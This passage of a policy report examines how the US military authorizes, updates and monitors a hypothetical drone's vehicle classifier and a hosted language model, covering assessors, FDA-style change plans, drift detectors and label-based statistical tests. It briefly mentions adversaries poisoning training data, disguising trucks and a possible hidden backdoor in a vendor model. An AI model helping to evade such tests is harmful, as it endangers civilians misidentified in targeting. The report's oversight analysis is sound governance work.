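Control assessors still have to decide whether the drone's safeguards work. Carroll argues that they often lack the expertise to do this for AI, and that the result is "compliance theater", in which they complete checklists without identifying the real risks. She reports that assessors already struggle with older technology. Some ask cloud programs for hardware documents that don't apply to them, and others have trouble with containers, a standard way of packaging software. A good assessment requires knowledge of threats, software and the mission, and few people have all three.

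The evidence for this is qualitative. Carroll found no baseline data on how long authorizations take, so she relied on public documents, earlier research, news reports and the experiences of officials, program managers and contractors. She cannot say what proportion of assessors lack AI skills or how many flawed models they have passed. Some of her sources also have reasons to blame assessors, since delays hurt program managers and contractors. Her examples from cloud computing make it plausible that the problem exists with AI, but they don't show how common it is.

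Assessors may well need less new knowledge than Carroll suggests. Every control in Appendix B comes from the general catalogue, and an assessor who has checked access limits on a personnel database can check them on a store of training images. The same goes for logs, encryption, supplier reviews and two-person approval. An intruder who wants to poison the drone's dataset or copy its model's weights must usually get past some of these controls first. NIST (2025) similarly describes its overlay project's mapping of controls to AI development as a way to build on organizations' existing practices.

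This argument is strongest for attacks that require unauthorized access, but it fails for attacks that arrive through legitimate channels. The painted truck appears in an ordinary picture, the planted sentence in an ordinary document, and the militia's photographs in an ordinary purchase. An assessor judging the defenses against these attacks must know whether the testers tried realistic disguises, how many they tried, and what error rate would be alarming. A conventional assessor could therefore review most of the drone's package, while a machine-learning specialist designs the attacks on the classifier and interprets the results. Carroll would go further and have automated red teams attack systems continuously.

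The department plans to train more of its own people. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) gave it one year to add AI-related challenges to cybersecurity training. Mark Gorak, a senior official in the CIO's office, said in November 2026 that AI would become a fundamental training requirement for all cybersecurity roles (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). He also said the department was short 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. A short course could teach an assessor to ask whether anyone has tested the classifier on painted trucks, but designing that test takes much more experience, and the people who have it are also in demand to build the models.

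## Approving model updates under a slow review process

Thirty days after the authorizing official signs the drone's ATO, the developers finish a new version of the classifier. Someone must decide whether the drone can use it under the existing authorization. Requiring a full review of every version would send a new package each month to assessors who are already in short supply, but if new versions needed no review, the drone would soon be flying with a model that no assessor had examined.

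### Which changes need a new decision

Instruction 8510.01 calls for new RMF work after a significant modification. In its tailoring guide, DoD expects that adding a model to an approved system will usually not require a new authorization, provided the model passes its security assessment. The authorizing official makes the final decision, and a system "should need a new authorization" if its risk posture changes.

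DoD's guide does not define "risk posture," and it discusses adding a model, whereas a retrained classifier replaces one. Because authorizing officials are not responsible for performance, a version that is secure but less accurate might not count as a change in risk posture. Carroll illustrates the consequence in her drone-swarm case. Soon after the ATO, the program manager has updates that operators need, but the authorizing official's staff has no time for a reassessment. The manager can release the updates based on their own interpretation of "significant" and ask for forgiveness later, or hold them back for months.

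A team can reduce this uncertainty by asking what a change could affect. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes such a test for government agencies that use AI in their decisions. An update would trigger extra process only if it significantly changed the outcomes, the reasoning behind them or the people affected. The drone's team can use this test to distinguish updates that look similar in a change log.

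Retraining on more pictures from the same camera and region is the easiest case. It alters the model's parameters, so the team must test the result, but the purpose and the data source stay the same. A new data source deserves more attention. If the developers start buying photographs from a contractor, the program has a new supplier to check and a new way for poisoned pictures to enter the training data. *Update Opacity* (2026) examines the European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, and lists new data sources, relabeling and altered test procedures among the changes that can matter for a system's approval.

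Changing the threshold can affect results a great deal even though the model file stays the same. Suppose the classifier gives each vehicle a score from 0 to 1 and labels it military if the score is above 0.5. Among 1,000 vehicles, half of them military, it labels 40 civilian vehicles as military and misses 40 military ones. If the unit raises the threshold to 0.8 to reduce false alarms, they might fall to 10 while missed vehicles rise to 120, lowering accuracy from 92% to 87%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the unit does with the labels, so the mission owner should decide whether to approve the change.

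A new mission can change the risk even if the software stays the same. When the second unit took the classifier from the front to the city, the probability that a "military" label was right fell from 92% to 19%. Under the EU's rules, a change to the intended purpose is a substantial modification and requires a new assessment. The drone's program would do well to require a new performance assessment when the mission changes, even where the security evidence still applies.

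A vendor may update a model without the team knowing. DoD tells programs to review a supplier again whenever it releases updated functionality, which assumes that the vendor announces the release. A unit that uses a vendor-hosted language model to summarize reports could keep 200 documents with approved summaries and run the documents through the model every morning. A sudden difference in the results would suggest that the vendor had replaced the model. The unit should then treat the model as new until the tests have been repeated.

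DoD also advises programs to define the conditions for retraining before a system enters service and to decide when a model stops learning. The second decision affects how many models need review. If each drone in a unit of 40 kept learning from its own flights, the unit would soon have 40 different classifiers.

### How long reviews take, and why

Carroll searched public and internal government repositories and found no government-wide baseline for how long an ATO takes, for the whole process or any stage of it. People also measure the time from different starting points. Program managers count from the contract award, authorizing officials from the arrival of a complete package, and contractors from the day they learn what the official requires.

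The available figures come from small samples. *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) drew on 17 interviews with Navy and Air Force personnel and gave an expected time of 6 to 18 months, with some cases reaching 24. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which the longest timeline was 36 months. The firm works for several federal organizations, so some of the projects may not be military. None of these figures measures how long an official takes to review a retrained model.

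The causes of delay are better documented than its length. An authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems and have only a handful of staff. No central directory lists these officials and their areas of authority, so program managers look for the right official through personal contacts. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year.

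Programs also struggle to find out what an authorizing official requires. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of these officials, who do not all use the same forms or procedures. Some keep their forms on portals that outsiders cannot open. In the firm's survey, waiting for credentials or portal access delayed more than half of the projects. Contracts may also omit the requirements. Carroll cites a 2021 GAO review in which three of five weapon programs had no cybersecurity process requirements in their contracts at award.

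Programs that don't know the requirements submit incomplete packages, which officials send back. Agencies told GAO that cloud providers often lacked complete documentation, but Carroll finds it hard to say how much of this is due to negligence and how much to a confusing process. Porchia and Finkenstadt's interviewees reported a similar problem in the military, where most people discovered their mistakes only at final approval.

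Incentives make the delays worse. An official who approves a system quickly may take the blame for a later breach, but faces no comparable penalty for asking for more documents. Program managers, who answer for cost and schedule, have the opposite incentive. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that fixes for known operational problems had waited for an ATO, and believed that civilians had died as a result. This is one person's account, and Carroll writes only that the deaths may have been preventable. Congress has since ordered the department to set deadlines for ATO decisions.

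Officials have a reason for their caution, however. In Carroll's drone-swarm case, the official refuses to approve the system with only its most important controls in place, fearing that the program will stop improving security once it has its ATO. A program under pressure to deliver might well do that, and withholding approval is the official's main leverage.

Carroll concludes from practitioners' reports, not measurements, that a disproportionate share of the time for a first ATO goes into early steps such as finding an official and learning the requirements. By the time the drone needs its first update, the program has done that work, so the 36-month figure is a poor guide to how long the update will wait, although the queue and the incentives remain. Some organizations shorten the queue by having other people approve small changes. Porchia and Finkenstadt report that at US Transportation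 Command, the authorizing official handles major authorizations, while lower-level staff or program leaders approve minor modifications.

### How old the classifier in service becomes

The effect of a slow review depends on how often the model changes. Suppose developers finish a new version of a drone's classifier every 30 days, each review takes 90 days, and the program can have only one review under way. The team submits a version on the day it is finished, day 0, and receives approval on day 90. The reviewers then start on the newest version, which reaches the drone on day 180. The first version keeps flying until then, so the classifier in service is always 90 to 180 days old, and two of every three versions never fly.

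If a review takes 7 days, the first version flies on day 7. The developers finish the next one on day 30, and it flies on day 37, so the classifier in service is 7 to 37 days old. In general, if a review takes *R* days and a new version appears every *T* days, the age runs from

*R* to *R* + *T*⌈*R*/*T*⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Both review times are illustrative.

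A slow review also delays the drone's response to a change. Suppose the militia switches to civilian pickup trucks the day after the team submits a version. With 90-day reviews, almost 180 days pass before the drone flies with a classifier trained on the pickups, even if the developers include them in their next version. Seven-day reviews would cut the wait to about 36 days. Adding reviewers helps less than shortening the review. If three 90-day reviews ran at once, every version would fly, but each would be 90 days old on its first flight and 120 on its last.

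A six-month-old classifier may work as well as it did in the acceptance tests if the roads, vehicles and camera have stayed the same. Approving an update faster helps only if the newer version is better.

### Why a newer version can be worse

Suppose the old and new classifiers label the same 1,000 test vehicles, including 50 ambulances. The old one makes 80 mistakes, three of them on ambulances. The new one fixes 30 of those mistakes and makes 20 new ones, which raises accuracy from 92% to 93%. But 12 of the new mistakes are on ambulances, so it mislabels 15 of the 50 (30%), up from three (6%). A commander who saw only the overall accuracy would approve the update.

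This can happen because training adjusts the same parameters for every kind of vehicle. If the newest pictures show many pickups and few ambulances, adjustments that make the model better at labeling pickups can make it worse at labeling ambulances. The new data may also include too few difficult cases, because analysts may choose to confirm the vehicles that are easiest to identify.

Chance matters as well. Developers who run the same training procedure twice can get models of different quality, for instance because the computer presents the examples in a different order. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes that developers publish an upper bound on how often their procedure produces a model below a stated standard. An auditor could check the bound with a small number of runs. If 5% of the drone's retraining runs fell below the standard, and the runs were independent, the chance of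 at least one bad version among 36 would be

1 − 0.95^36 ≈ 84%.

Before each release, the team therefore needs regression tests, which check that a change has not damaged something that used to work. The team should first run the old and new versions on the same pictures and examine every case that only the old one gets right. It should set separate error limits for vehicles such as ambulances and school buses, where a mistake is especially serious. It should also repeat the tests with painted and disguised trucks, because retraining can make the classifier vulnerable again to a known trick. Finally, it should run the classifier on the drone's own processor with video compressed as it is in service, or it may miss a problem like the blurred pictures at the ground station.

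Small losses in accuracy can add up over many updates. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance for makers of AI-enabled medical devices, recommends testing each new version against both the original and the most recent one. If the drone's team compared each version only with the last and tolerated a loss of one percentage point each time, every version could pass while accuracy fell from 92% to 56% over 36 updates. A comparison with the original would expose the decline within a few months.

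The test pictures also become less useful with reuse, because developers who see the results on the same 1,000 vehicles every month will gradually make choices that suit those vehicles. FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this if they use test data more than once. The drone's team could keep the pictures away from the developers and replace some of them regularly. It should also keep the previous version of the model ready to reinstall. DoD notes that containers make it possible to roll a model back, and FDA asks whether a manufacturer has criteria for doing so.

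### Approving a set of changes in advance

FDA has an alternative to reviewing every significant update. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a new device, and FDA reviews the two together. If a later change is in the plan and passes the tests the plan sets out, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

The plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, which should be few, specific and testable. They must keep the device within its intended use. This part also states how often updates will come, whether software will install them automatically and whether every device will receive the same updates. The second part is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, evaluating the result and telling users. It includes the criteria the updated model must meet, which the manufacturer sets before seeing any results. The third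 part weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

If a version fails for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, and a significant one will probably need a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same limits in FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance. A manufacturer who departs from an authorized plan may face seizure of the device or a court injunction.

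One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original. A version that meets both conditions can go to hospitals. In a second scenario, the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The new ability needs a new application because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

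*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra et al., 2026) describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that analyzes chest scans for a lung disease. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the old version takes over when the lung capacity measurement is missing. The researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version correctly identified 44.6% of patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of those without it, up from 86.6%. Neither gain was statistically significant. The new version met both of the plan's requirements, which were to reach the same statistical targets as the original device and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version on either measure.

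The drone's program would need a stricter margin, because a loss of almost 10 points would raise the classifier's mistakes from 80 to nearly 180 in every 1,000. But a margin of zero would reject about half of all equally good versions, because random variation in a fresh sample of 1,000 vehicles would make them look worse than the original. A limit of 95 mistakes would let most of those versions through and still stop one that made 130.

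Change plans are still uncommon in medicine. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 machine learning-enabled devices that FDA authorized in 2024 (16.7%). The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A change plan also does little about a model that deteriorates between updates. According to *AEGIS*, FDA's database of harmful incidents cannot capture gradual decline because such decline is not a reportable event.

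### Whether change plans suit military systems

A plan for the drone could allow retraining every 30 days on pictures from the same camera and region, with the same two labels and a threshold between 0.45 and 0.55. Each version could make at most 95 mistakes on the 1,000 protected test pictures and mislabel at most five of the 50 ambulances, and it would have to resist known disguises as well as the original did. A new camera, data supplier, region or use of the labels would require a new decision. If the program could finish these tests in seven days, the classifier in service would be 7 to 37 days old, and the authorizing official would not have to review a package every month.

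DoD's guide does not appear to rule this out. It already calls for programs to set retraining conditions in advance and to agree with the authorizing official on the criteria a model must meet before it advances. The official could approve the plan as part of the ATO, much as staff at Transportation Command handle minor changes without a new authorization. This would be narrower than a continuous authorization, which covers a team's whole process for developing and releasing software. Porchia and Finkenstadt call for research on certifying partial updates to AI models without recertifying the full system, which suggests that the military did not yet have an established method for this in 2025.

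FDA judges both safety and effectiveness, but a military plan would need two signatures. The authorizing official could approve the limits on data sources and file handling, while the mission owner would have to accept the 95 mistakes and the five ambulances. Enforcement would also be weaker because the official and the program belong to the same department, whereas FDA is separate from the companies it regulates. The official could revoke the ATO of a program that ignored its plan, but this would ground a drone that troops may depend on.

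Evidence is harder to collect in war than in a hospital. Surgical pathology supported the diagnosis for 94.7% of the patients in the Fibresolve study. The drone's analysts confirm five vehicles a day, so they would need 60 days to collect 300 recent cases. By then, the developers would have finished two more versions. The program could test on older pictures or stage vehicles on a training range, but neither would show what the enemy is doing this month.

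The most serious difficulty is that the enemy can adapt. Unlike lung disease, a militia that learned which disguises the team tests could switch to another to avoid detection. The military would therefore have to keep the tests secret, whereas FDA recommends that manufacturers publish a summary of theirs. The list of disguises would also need regular additions, which the plan could permit without a new decision as long as they only made the tests harder.

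Some adaptations would fail the tests because the test labels are out of date. Suppose 100 of the protected pictures show pickup trucks that analysts labeled civilian in spring, and by autumn the militia is fighting from similar trucks. A classifier that has correctly learned to call them military would be marked wrong on up to 100 more pictures and would fail, while the outdated version would pass. The team would have to relabel the pictures before testing the update. The decision to relabel them should stay outside the plan, because it changes which vehicles the unit treats as military and puts civilians who drive similar trucks at risk of attack.

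An advance plan is therefore most useful for routine retraining in familiar conditions, which would probably account for most of the drone's 36 updates. It helps least when the enemy's behavior changes suddenly and the unit most urgently needs a new classifier, so the program still needs an authorizing official and a mission owner who can decide within days.

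## Measuring whether a deployed model still works

An authorizing official and a mission owner can replace a failing classifier within days only if they know it is failing. Suppose the accuracy of the drone's classifier falls from 92% to 85%. It then mislabels 150 of every 1,000 vehicles instead of 80, but it still labels every vehicle as quickly as before and in the same format. To notice the drop, someone has to compare the labels with what the vehicles actually were.

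### What security monitoring collects

Section 3.1.6 of DoD's tailoring guide describes how programs should monitor an AI system in service. The cybersecurity team scans the system for known vulnerabilities, installs patches for flaws that US Cyber Command announces, and reviews the security controls at least once a year. The team should also scan the system whenever the program adds a new model. These checks and the program's configuration records don't show whether the system labels vehicles correctly.

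DoD calls the ability to monitor an AI system's performance and security "of utmost importance", but adds that the CDAO and system owners will probably have to decide how often to measure performance and how far it may fall. In Appendix B, it lists only four monitoring controls for models: continuous monitoring, risk monitoring, incident monitoring and vulnerability scanning. The three threats it lists for this phase are all hostile acts, such as flooding a model with junk data, and do not include natural conditions such as snow. An official may accept the risk of not monitoring a system if the program justifies this in writing and documents an exception to policy.

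The CDAO's guidance includes a Responsible AI Toolkit. Its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* calls for programs to set up continuous monitoring for drift, changes in the operational context and human error, and to have a way to switch off or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways. The drone's program still has to decide how many labels to check, how often, and what result should ground the drone.

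Civilian experts have not settled these questions either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It uses the term "functionality monitoring" for checking that a system still works as intended. The obstacles it lists include missing performance baselines and thresholds, a shortage of reliable correct answers, and the difficulty of detecting drift. How often to monitor is an open question, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report concentrates on generative AI, but the same obstacles apply to a vehicle classifier.

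Medicine has a similar gap despite its stricter regulator. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper argues that monitoring should use tests that have known error rates and need as few confirmed answers as possible.

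### Changed inputs and changed answers

Engineers can look for a change in a model's inputs without knowing any correct answers. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The team sorts pictures into bins, for example by the light in which the drone took them, and compares each bin's share of the test pictures, *p*ᵢ, with its share of the pictures from service, *q*ᵢ:

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

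If the shares are the same, the index is zero. Suppose 80% of the test pictures show vehicles in daylight and 20% at dusk, and by winter the shares are 60% and 40%. Then

PSI = (0.6 − 0.8) ln(0.6/0.8) + (0.4 − 0.2) ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20.

Many companies raise an alarm at 0.2, so the drone's team would probably investigate.

The index does not show whether the shift has reduced accuracy. If the classifier is 92% accurate both in daylight and at dusk, its overall accuracy stays at 92%. If it is 95% accurate in daylight and 80% at dusk, its overall accuracy falls from 92% to 89%. The reverse shift, from 60% daylight to 80%, gives the same index of 0.20 but raises accuracy from 89% to 92%. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) makes the same criticism of shift detectors in general, which can raise alarms when a shift has not made the model worse.

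Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 vehicles are civilian pickup trucks, and the classifier labels all 100 correctly. The militia then takes over 70 of them without changing how they look or where they drive. The classifier still labels them civilian, so it makes 70 more mistakes and its accuracy falls to 85%. The pictures are the same as before, so the index stays at zero, whichever bins the team chooses.

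| Event | Security records | Pictures without confirmed labels | Confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground station misses a patch | Visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Snow covers the roads | Not visible | Visible | Visible if accuracy falls |
| The militia takes over civilian pickups | Not visible | Not visible | Visible |

Researchers are working on ways to estimate accuracy itself without recent labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) aims to estimate both a model's current performance and how much lost performance each possible repair would recover. Such a method could help the drone's team decide whether to address the snow or a dirty lens first. It would not help with the pickups unless the team had another source of information, because the pictures would look the same as before and an estimate based only on them could not change.

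### False alarms from drift detectors

Drift detectors can also raise an alarm when the data has not changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset of census records. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm for three of the five detectors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and adversarial validation trains a second model to tell new data from old.

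| Records per day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Adversarial validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The PSI is unreliable for small batches because random variation can raise it even when nothing has changed. Singh used ten bins, so a batch of 50 averages only five records per bin, and a bin can easily hold three or eight by chance. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average index of roughly 9/*n* for a batch of *n* records, or 0.18 for a batch of 50. A drone team that calculated the index every day from 50 pictures could expect frequent false alarms. Pooling four days of pictures would remove most of them.

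A detector that rarely raises false alarms may be insensitive. Singh also shifted the ages in the records by 5 to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, and adversarial validation on at most 46%. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy, compares all the columns at once. It gave very few false alarms but missed almost every real shift with its default settings. These results come from one dataset of tabular records, so they are a weak guide to which detector would work best on pictures of vehicles. They still give the team a good reason to test its own detector on both unchanged and deliberately altered data.

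### How many confirmed labels a test needs

Confirmed labels measure accuracy directly, but the drone's analysts can confirm only five vehicles a day. To calculate how many labels a test needs, the team first chooses two error rates. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy is still 92%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if accuracy has fallen to a lower value. The second figure is the test's power. The test is one-sided because the team wants an alarm only for a fall. If *p*₀ is the original accuracy and *p*₁ the lower one, the number of labels is approximately

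*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%.

For a fall from 92% to 85%, the formula gives (0.446 + 0.301)/0.07 ≈ 10.7. Squaring the unrounded value gives 114 labels, which the analysts need 23 days to collect. Among 114 vehicles, a classifier still at 92% accuracy would make about nine mistakes on average, and one that had fallen to 85% would make about 17. For a fall to 90%, the numerator hardly changes, but the denominator shrinks to 0.02, so the test needs about 1,220 labels, which take eight months to collect.

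By then the developers would have replaced the classifier eight times. The 150 or so labels collected for each version are enough to detect a fall of about six percentage points. Pooling the labels from several versions would show only that they were worse on average, not which one had failed. To detect a two-point fall within 30 days, analysts would have to confirm about 41 vehicles a day.

The original 92% is also an estimate, based on 1,000 vehicles. Its margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points either way, so the classifier's true accuracy could have been 90.5% from the start. The formula doesn't account for this uncertainty. It also assumes that the analysts choose vehicles at random and identify them correctly, which is hard to do in a war.

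Before the classifier enters service, the mission owner should therefore decide how large a fall would matter. If a two-point fall would make the classifier unsafe to use, the program needs more analysts or another source of labels. If only a seven-point fall would matter, five labels a day are enough, but the unit may rely on a failing classifier for more than three weeks before the alarm goes off.

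### Repeated tests

A team that does not want to wait 23 days might test the classifier every week, using that week's 35 labels. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%.

The team could expect two or three false alarms a year even if the classifier never got worse. Each could ground the drone for no reason, and after a few, the unit may start to ignore the alarms.

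The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% chance of a false alarm among the 52 tests, so that each has a chance of about 0.1%. This makes each test much less likely to detect a real drop in accuracy. An alarm would require at least ten mistakes in a week's 35 labels, and a classifier whose accuracy had fallen to 85% would make that many in only 3% of weeks. Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms in the census experiment, but the counts in the paper's tables are identical with and without it.

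Sequential tests are designed for data that arrives bit by bit. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses an approach called testing by betting, in which the team bets imaginary money that the model has become worse. The drone's team could start with a balance of 1 and multiply it by 0.15/0.08 = 1.875 after each mistake and by 0.85/0.92 ≈ 0.924 after each correct label. If the classifier is still 92% accurate, the average multiplier is

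0.08 × 1.875 + 0.92 × 0.924 ≈ 1,

so the bet is fair. In a fair game, the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the balance after every label, for as long as it likes, and sound the alarm at 20 with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

If the classifier's accuracy is 85% from the first day, the balance takes 111 to 134 labels on average to reach 20, or 22 to 27 days. That is about as long as the single test takes, but a severe failure would trigger the alarm much sooner. A drop in accuracy that begins later takes longer to detect because the balance shrinks while the classifier works well. After 150 labels at 92% accuracy, a typical balance is about 0.03, and the team would need roughly 240 more labels, or seven weeks, to detect a drop to 85%.

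Change-point methods deal with this problem by assuming that the data follows one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterward. One version resets the balance to 1 whenever it drops below 1, so a long good record cannot hide a new failure. With this reset, the team can no longer limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm, only how often false alarms occur on average. The drone's team could instead start a new bet with each monthly version of the classifier, but even with a 5% limit on each bet, the chance of at least one false alarm over 12 bets a year could still reach 46%.

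### Adding labels from a second model

A larger model can help estimate a deployed model's error rate when few labels have been confirmed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a second model labels the unchecked inputs, and the confirmed labels are used to correct for that model's errors. Suppose a large model on the ground disagrees with a drone's classifier on 12% of unchecked pictures. On pictures whose labels analysts have confirmed, the large model disagrees with the classifier on 11%, but the classifier is wrong on only 9%. The estimated error rate is then 12% + (9% − 11%) = 10%.

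The researchers tested the method with one confirmed label and 15 unchecked inputs at each step. They allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, compared with 5% in the drone example. In the first experiment, they gradually added noise to small photographs until an image classifier's average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a sequential test that used only the confirmed labels did so at about step 800. A method that used no confirmed labels had raised no alarm by the end of the experiment.

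In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions. They switched to harder questions at step 200, and the model's average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for confirmed labels alone. With a better second model, GPT-4.1, it raised the alarm at about step 450.

At five labels a day, the combined method would detect the image classifier's failure after 32 days instead of 40, and the language model's after 44 days instead of 50, which is a modest improvement. The method averages the error over the whole run, so it detects late failures slowly. If the drone's classifier had an error rate of 8% for 200 days and then 15%, the average would take another 80 days to reach 10%.

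### Failures that overall accuracy hides

Overall accuracy can hide a failure in service, just as it hid the retrained version's mistakes on ambulances. If the classifier began to mislabel 25 of the 50 ambulances in every 1,000 vehicles, up from three, and did no worse on anything else, its overall accuracy would fall only from 92% to 89.8%. With five random labels a day, the team would need nearly seven months to detect that fall, and during that time half the ambulances would appear to the unit as military vehicles.

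A loss in one terrain can even disappear from the average. Suppose 90% of the vehicles are on open roads and 10% are in forest, and the classifier starts at 92% accuracy in both. After the developers retrain it on many new pictures of roads, its accuracy rises to 95% there and falls to 65% in the forest. The overall figure is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92%,

exactly as before. A perfect test of overall accuracy would never raise an alarm, although a patrol in the forest would now be relying on a classifier that was wrong about one vehicle in three.

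The remedy is to measure accuracy separately for each group that matters, but rare groups have few labels. If one vehicle in 20 is an ambulance, the analysts confirm one every four days on average. To detect a rise in the ambulance error rate from 6% to 30%, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection as before, they need 14 confirmed ambulances, or about 56 days of labels. Separate tests also bring back the problem of repeated testing. A team that tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in each round, if the tests are independent.

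The team can learn more from the same number of labels by choosing some of the vehicles from important groups and the rest at random. Analysts can tell from the drone's position which pictures come from the forest, so they could take two of each day's five labels from there and correct for the extra share when calculating overall accuracy. Ambulances are harder to single out because the classifier labels vehicles only as military or civilian. Someone would have to look through the pictures for red crosses, including those the classifier labeled military. The mission owner should name the important groups in advance, because a team that searches through dozens of groups afterward will usually find one that looks bad by chance.

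### Monitoring a language model that someone else runs

The unit's document summarizer can get worse for more reasons than the drone's classifier can. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in users' prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, the tools it uses and its rules for refusing requests. The vendor controls several of these. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a case in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to a hosted model. At that rate, 32 of the unit's 200 daily test documents could be affected even if nobody had updated the model.

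Running 200 documents every morning costs money and takes up analysts' time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect that a model has changed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some vendors return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded these values. The values vary slightly even between identical requests, so the researchers tested whether the averages from two periods differed by more than chance would produce.

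In laboratory tests on altered versions of five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the method detected changes as small as one step of further training. It distinguished changed models from unchanged ones slightly better than a test with 100 algebra questions, and much better than a comparison of the models' written answers. Checking a model every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the written answers.

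Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a vendor offers a model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. Among vendors, the rate ranged from 2.2 changes a year for Fireworks to none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No vendor confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply to the researchers' questions, and two declined to give details.

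Like the PSI, the method detects a change without showing whether the model got worse. A suspected change might be a new graphics chip, an improvement or a hidden backdoor. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through a large online marketplace returned the necessary values, so a military buyer would have to require them in the contract. Prompting the model with the letter "x" also cannot reveal a problem with the documents that the summarizer retrieves.

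The unit could use the hourly check to decide when to run its 200 test documents outside the daily schedule. Analysts would still have to compare a random sample of real summaries with the original reports, because the test documents don't change as the enemy's activities and the reports about them do.

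## Collecting monitoring data in military operations

Testing a drone's image classifier after deployment requires retrieving the pictures it classified and finding out what they showed. For example, a drone might photograph a pickup truck outside a village, and the classifier might give the truck a score of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, and label it civilian. To check that label, the unit has to save the picture, transmit it, put it on a network cleared to hold it, and learn who was driving. If any of these steps fails, the unit can't determine whether the classifier was right, and the cases lost this way are often the ones that would have revealed a problem.

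### From the camera to the analysts

The monitoring record should contain the picture, score, label, threshold, model version, time and position. The operator needs only the label in flight, but if a program kept only the label to save space, nobody could check it later. Without the model version, the developers also could not tell which of their monthly classifiers had produced it.

The drone has to store the record until it lands or finds a clear radio channel. Suppose it photographs 1,000 vehicles but has room for only 500 pictures. Software that overwrites the oldest pictures would lose the first 500, possibly including the one of the truck. Software that keeps a random 500 would give each picture the same chance of reaching the analysts.

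After landing, the crew can copy the pictures by cable, but the analysts may be hundreds of kilometers away. If each picture is 2 megabytes and the base can spare 100 kilobits a second for monitoring, sending all 1,000 takes 44 hours, so the backlog grows every day. Sending 50 random pictures takes a little over two hours. Sending the rest of each record, about a kilobyte of text, takes 80 seconds for all 1,000 vehicles.

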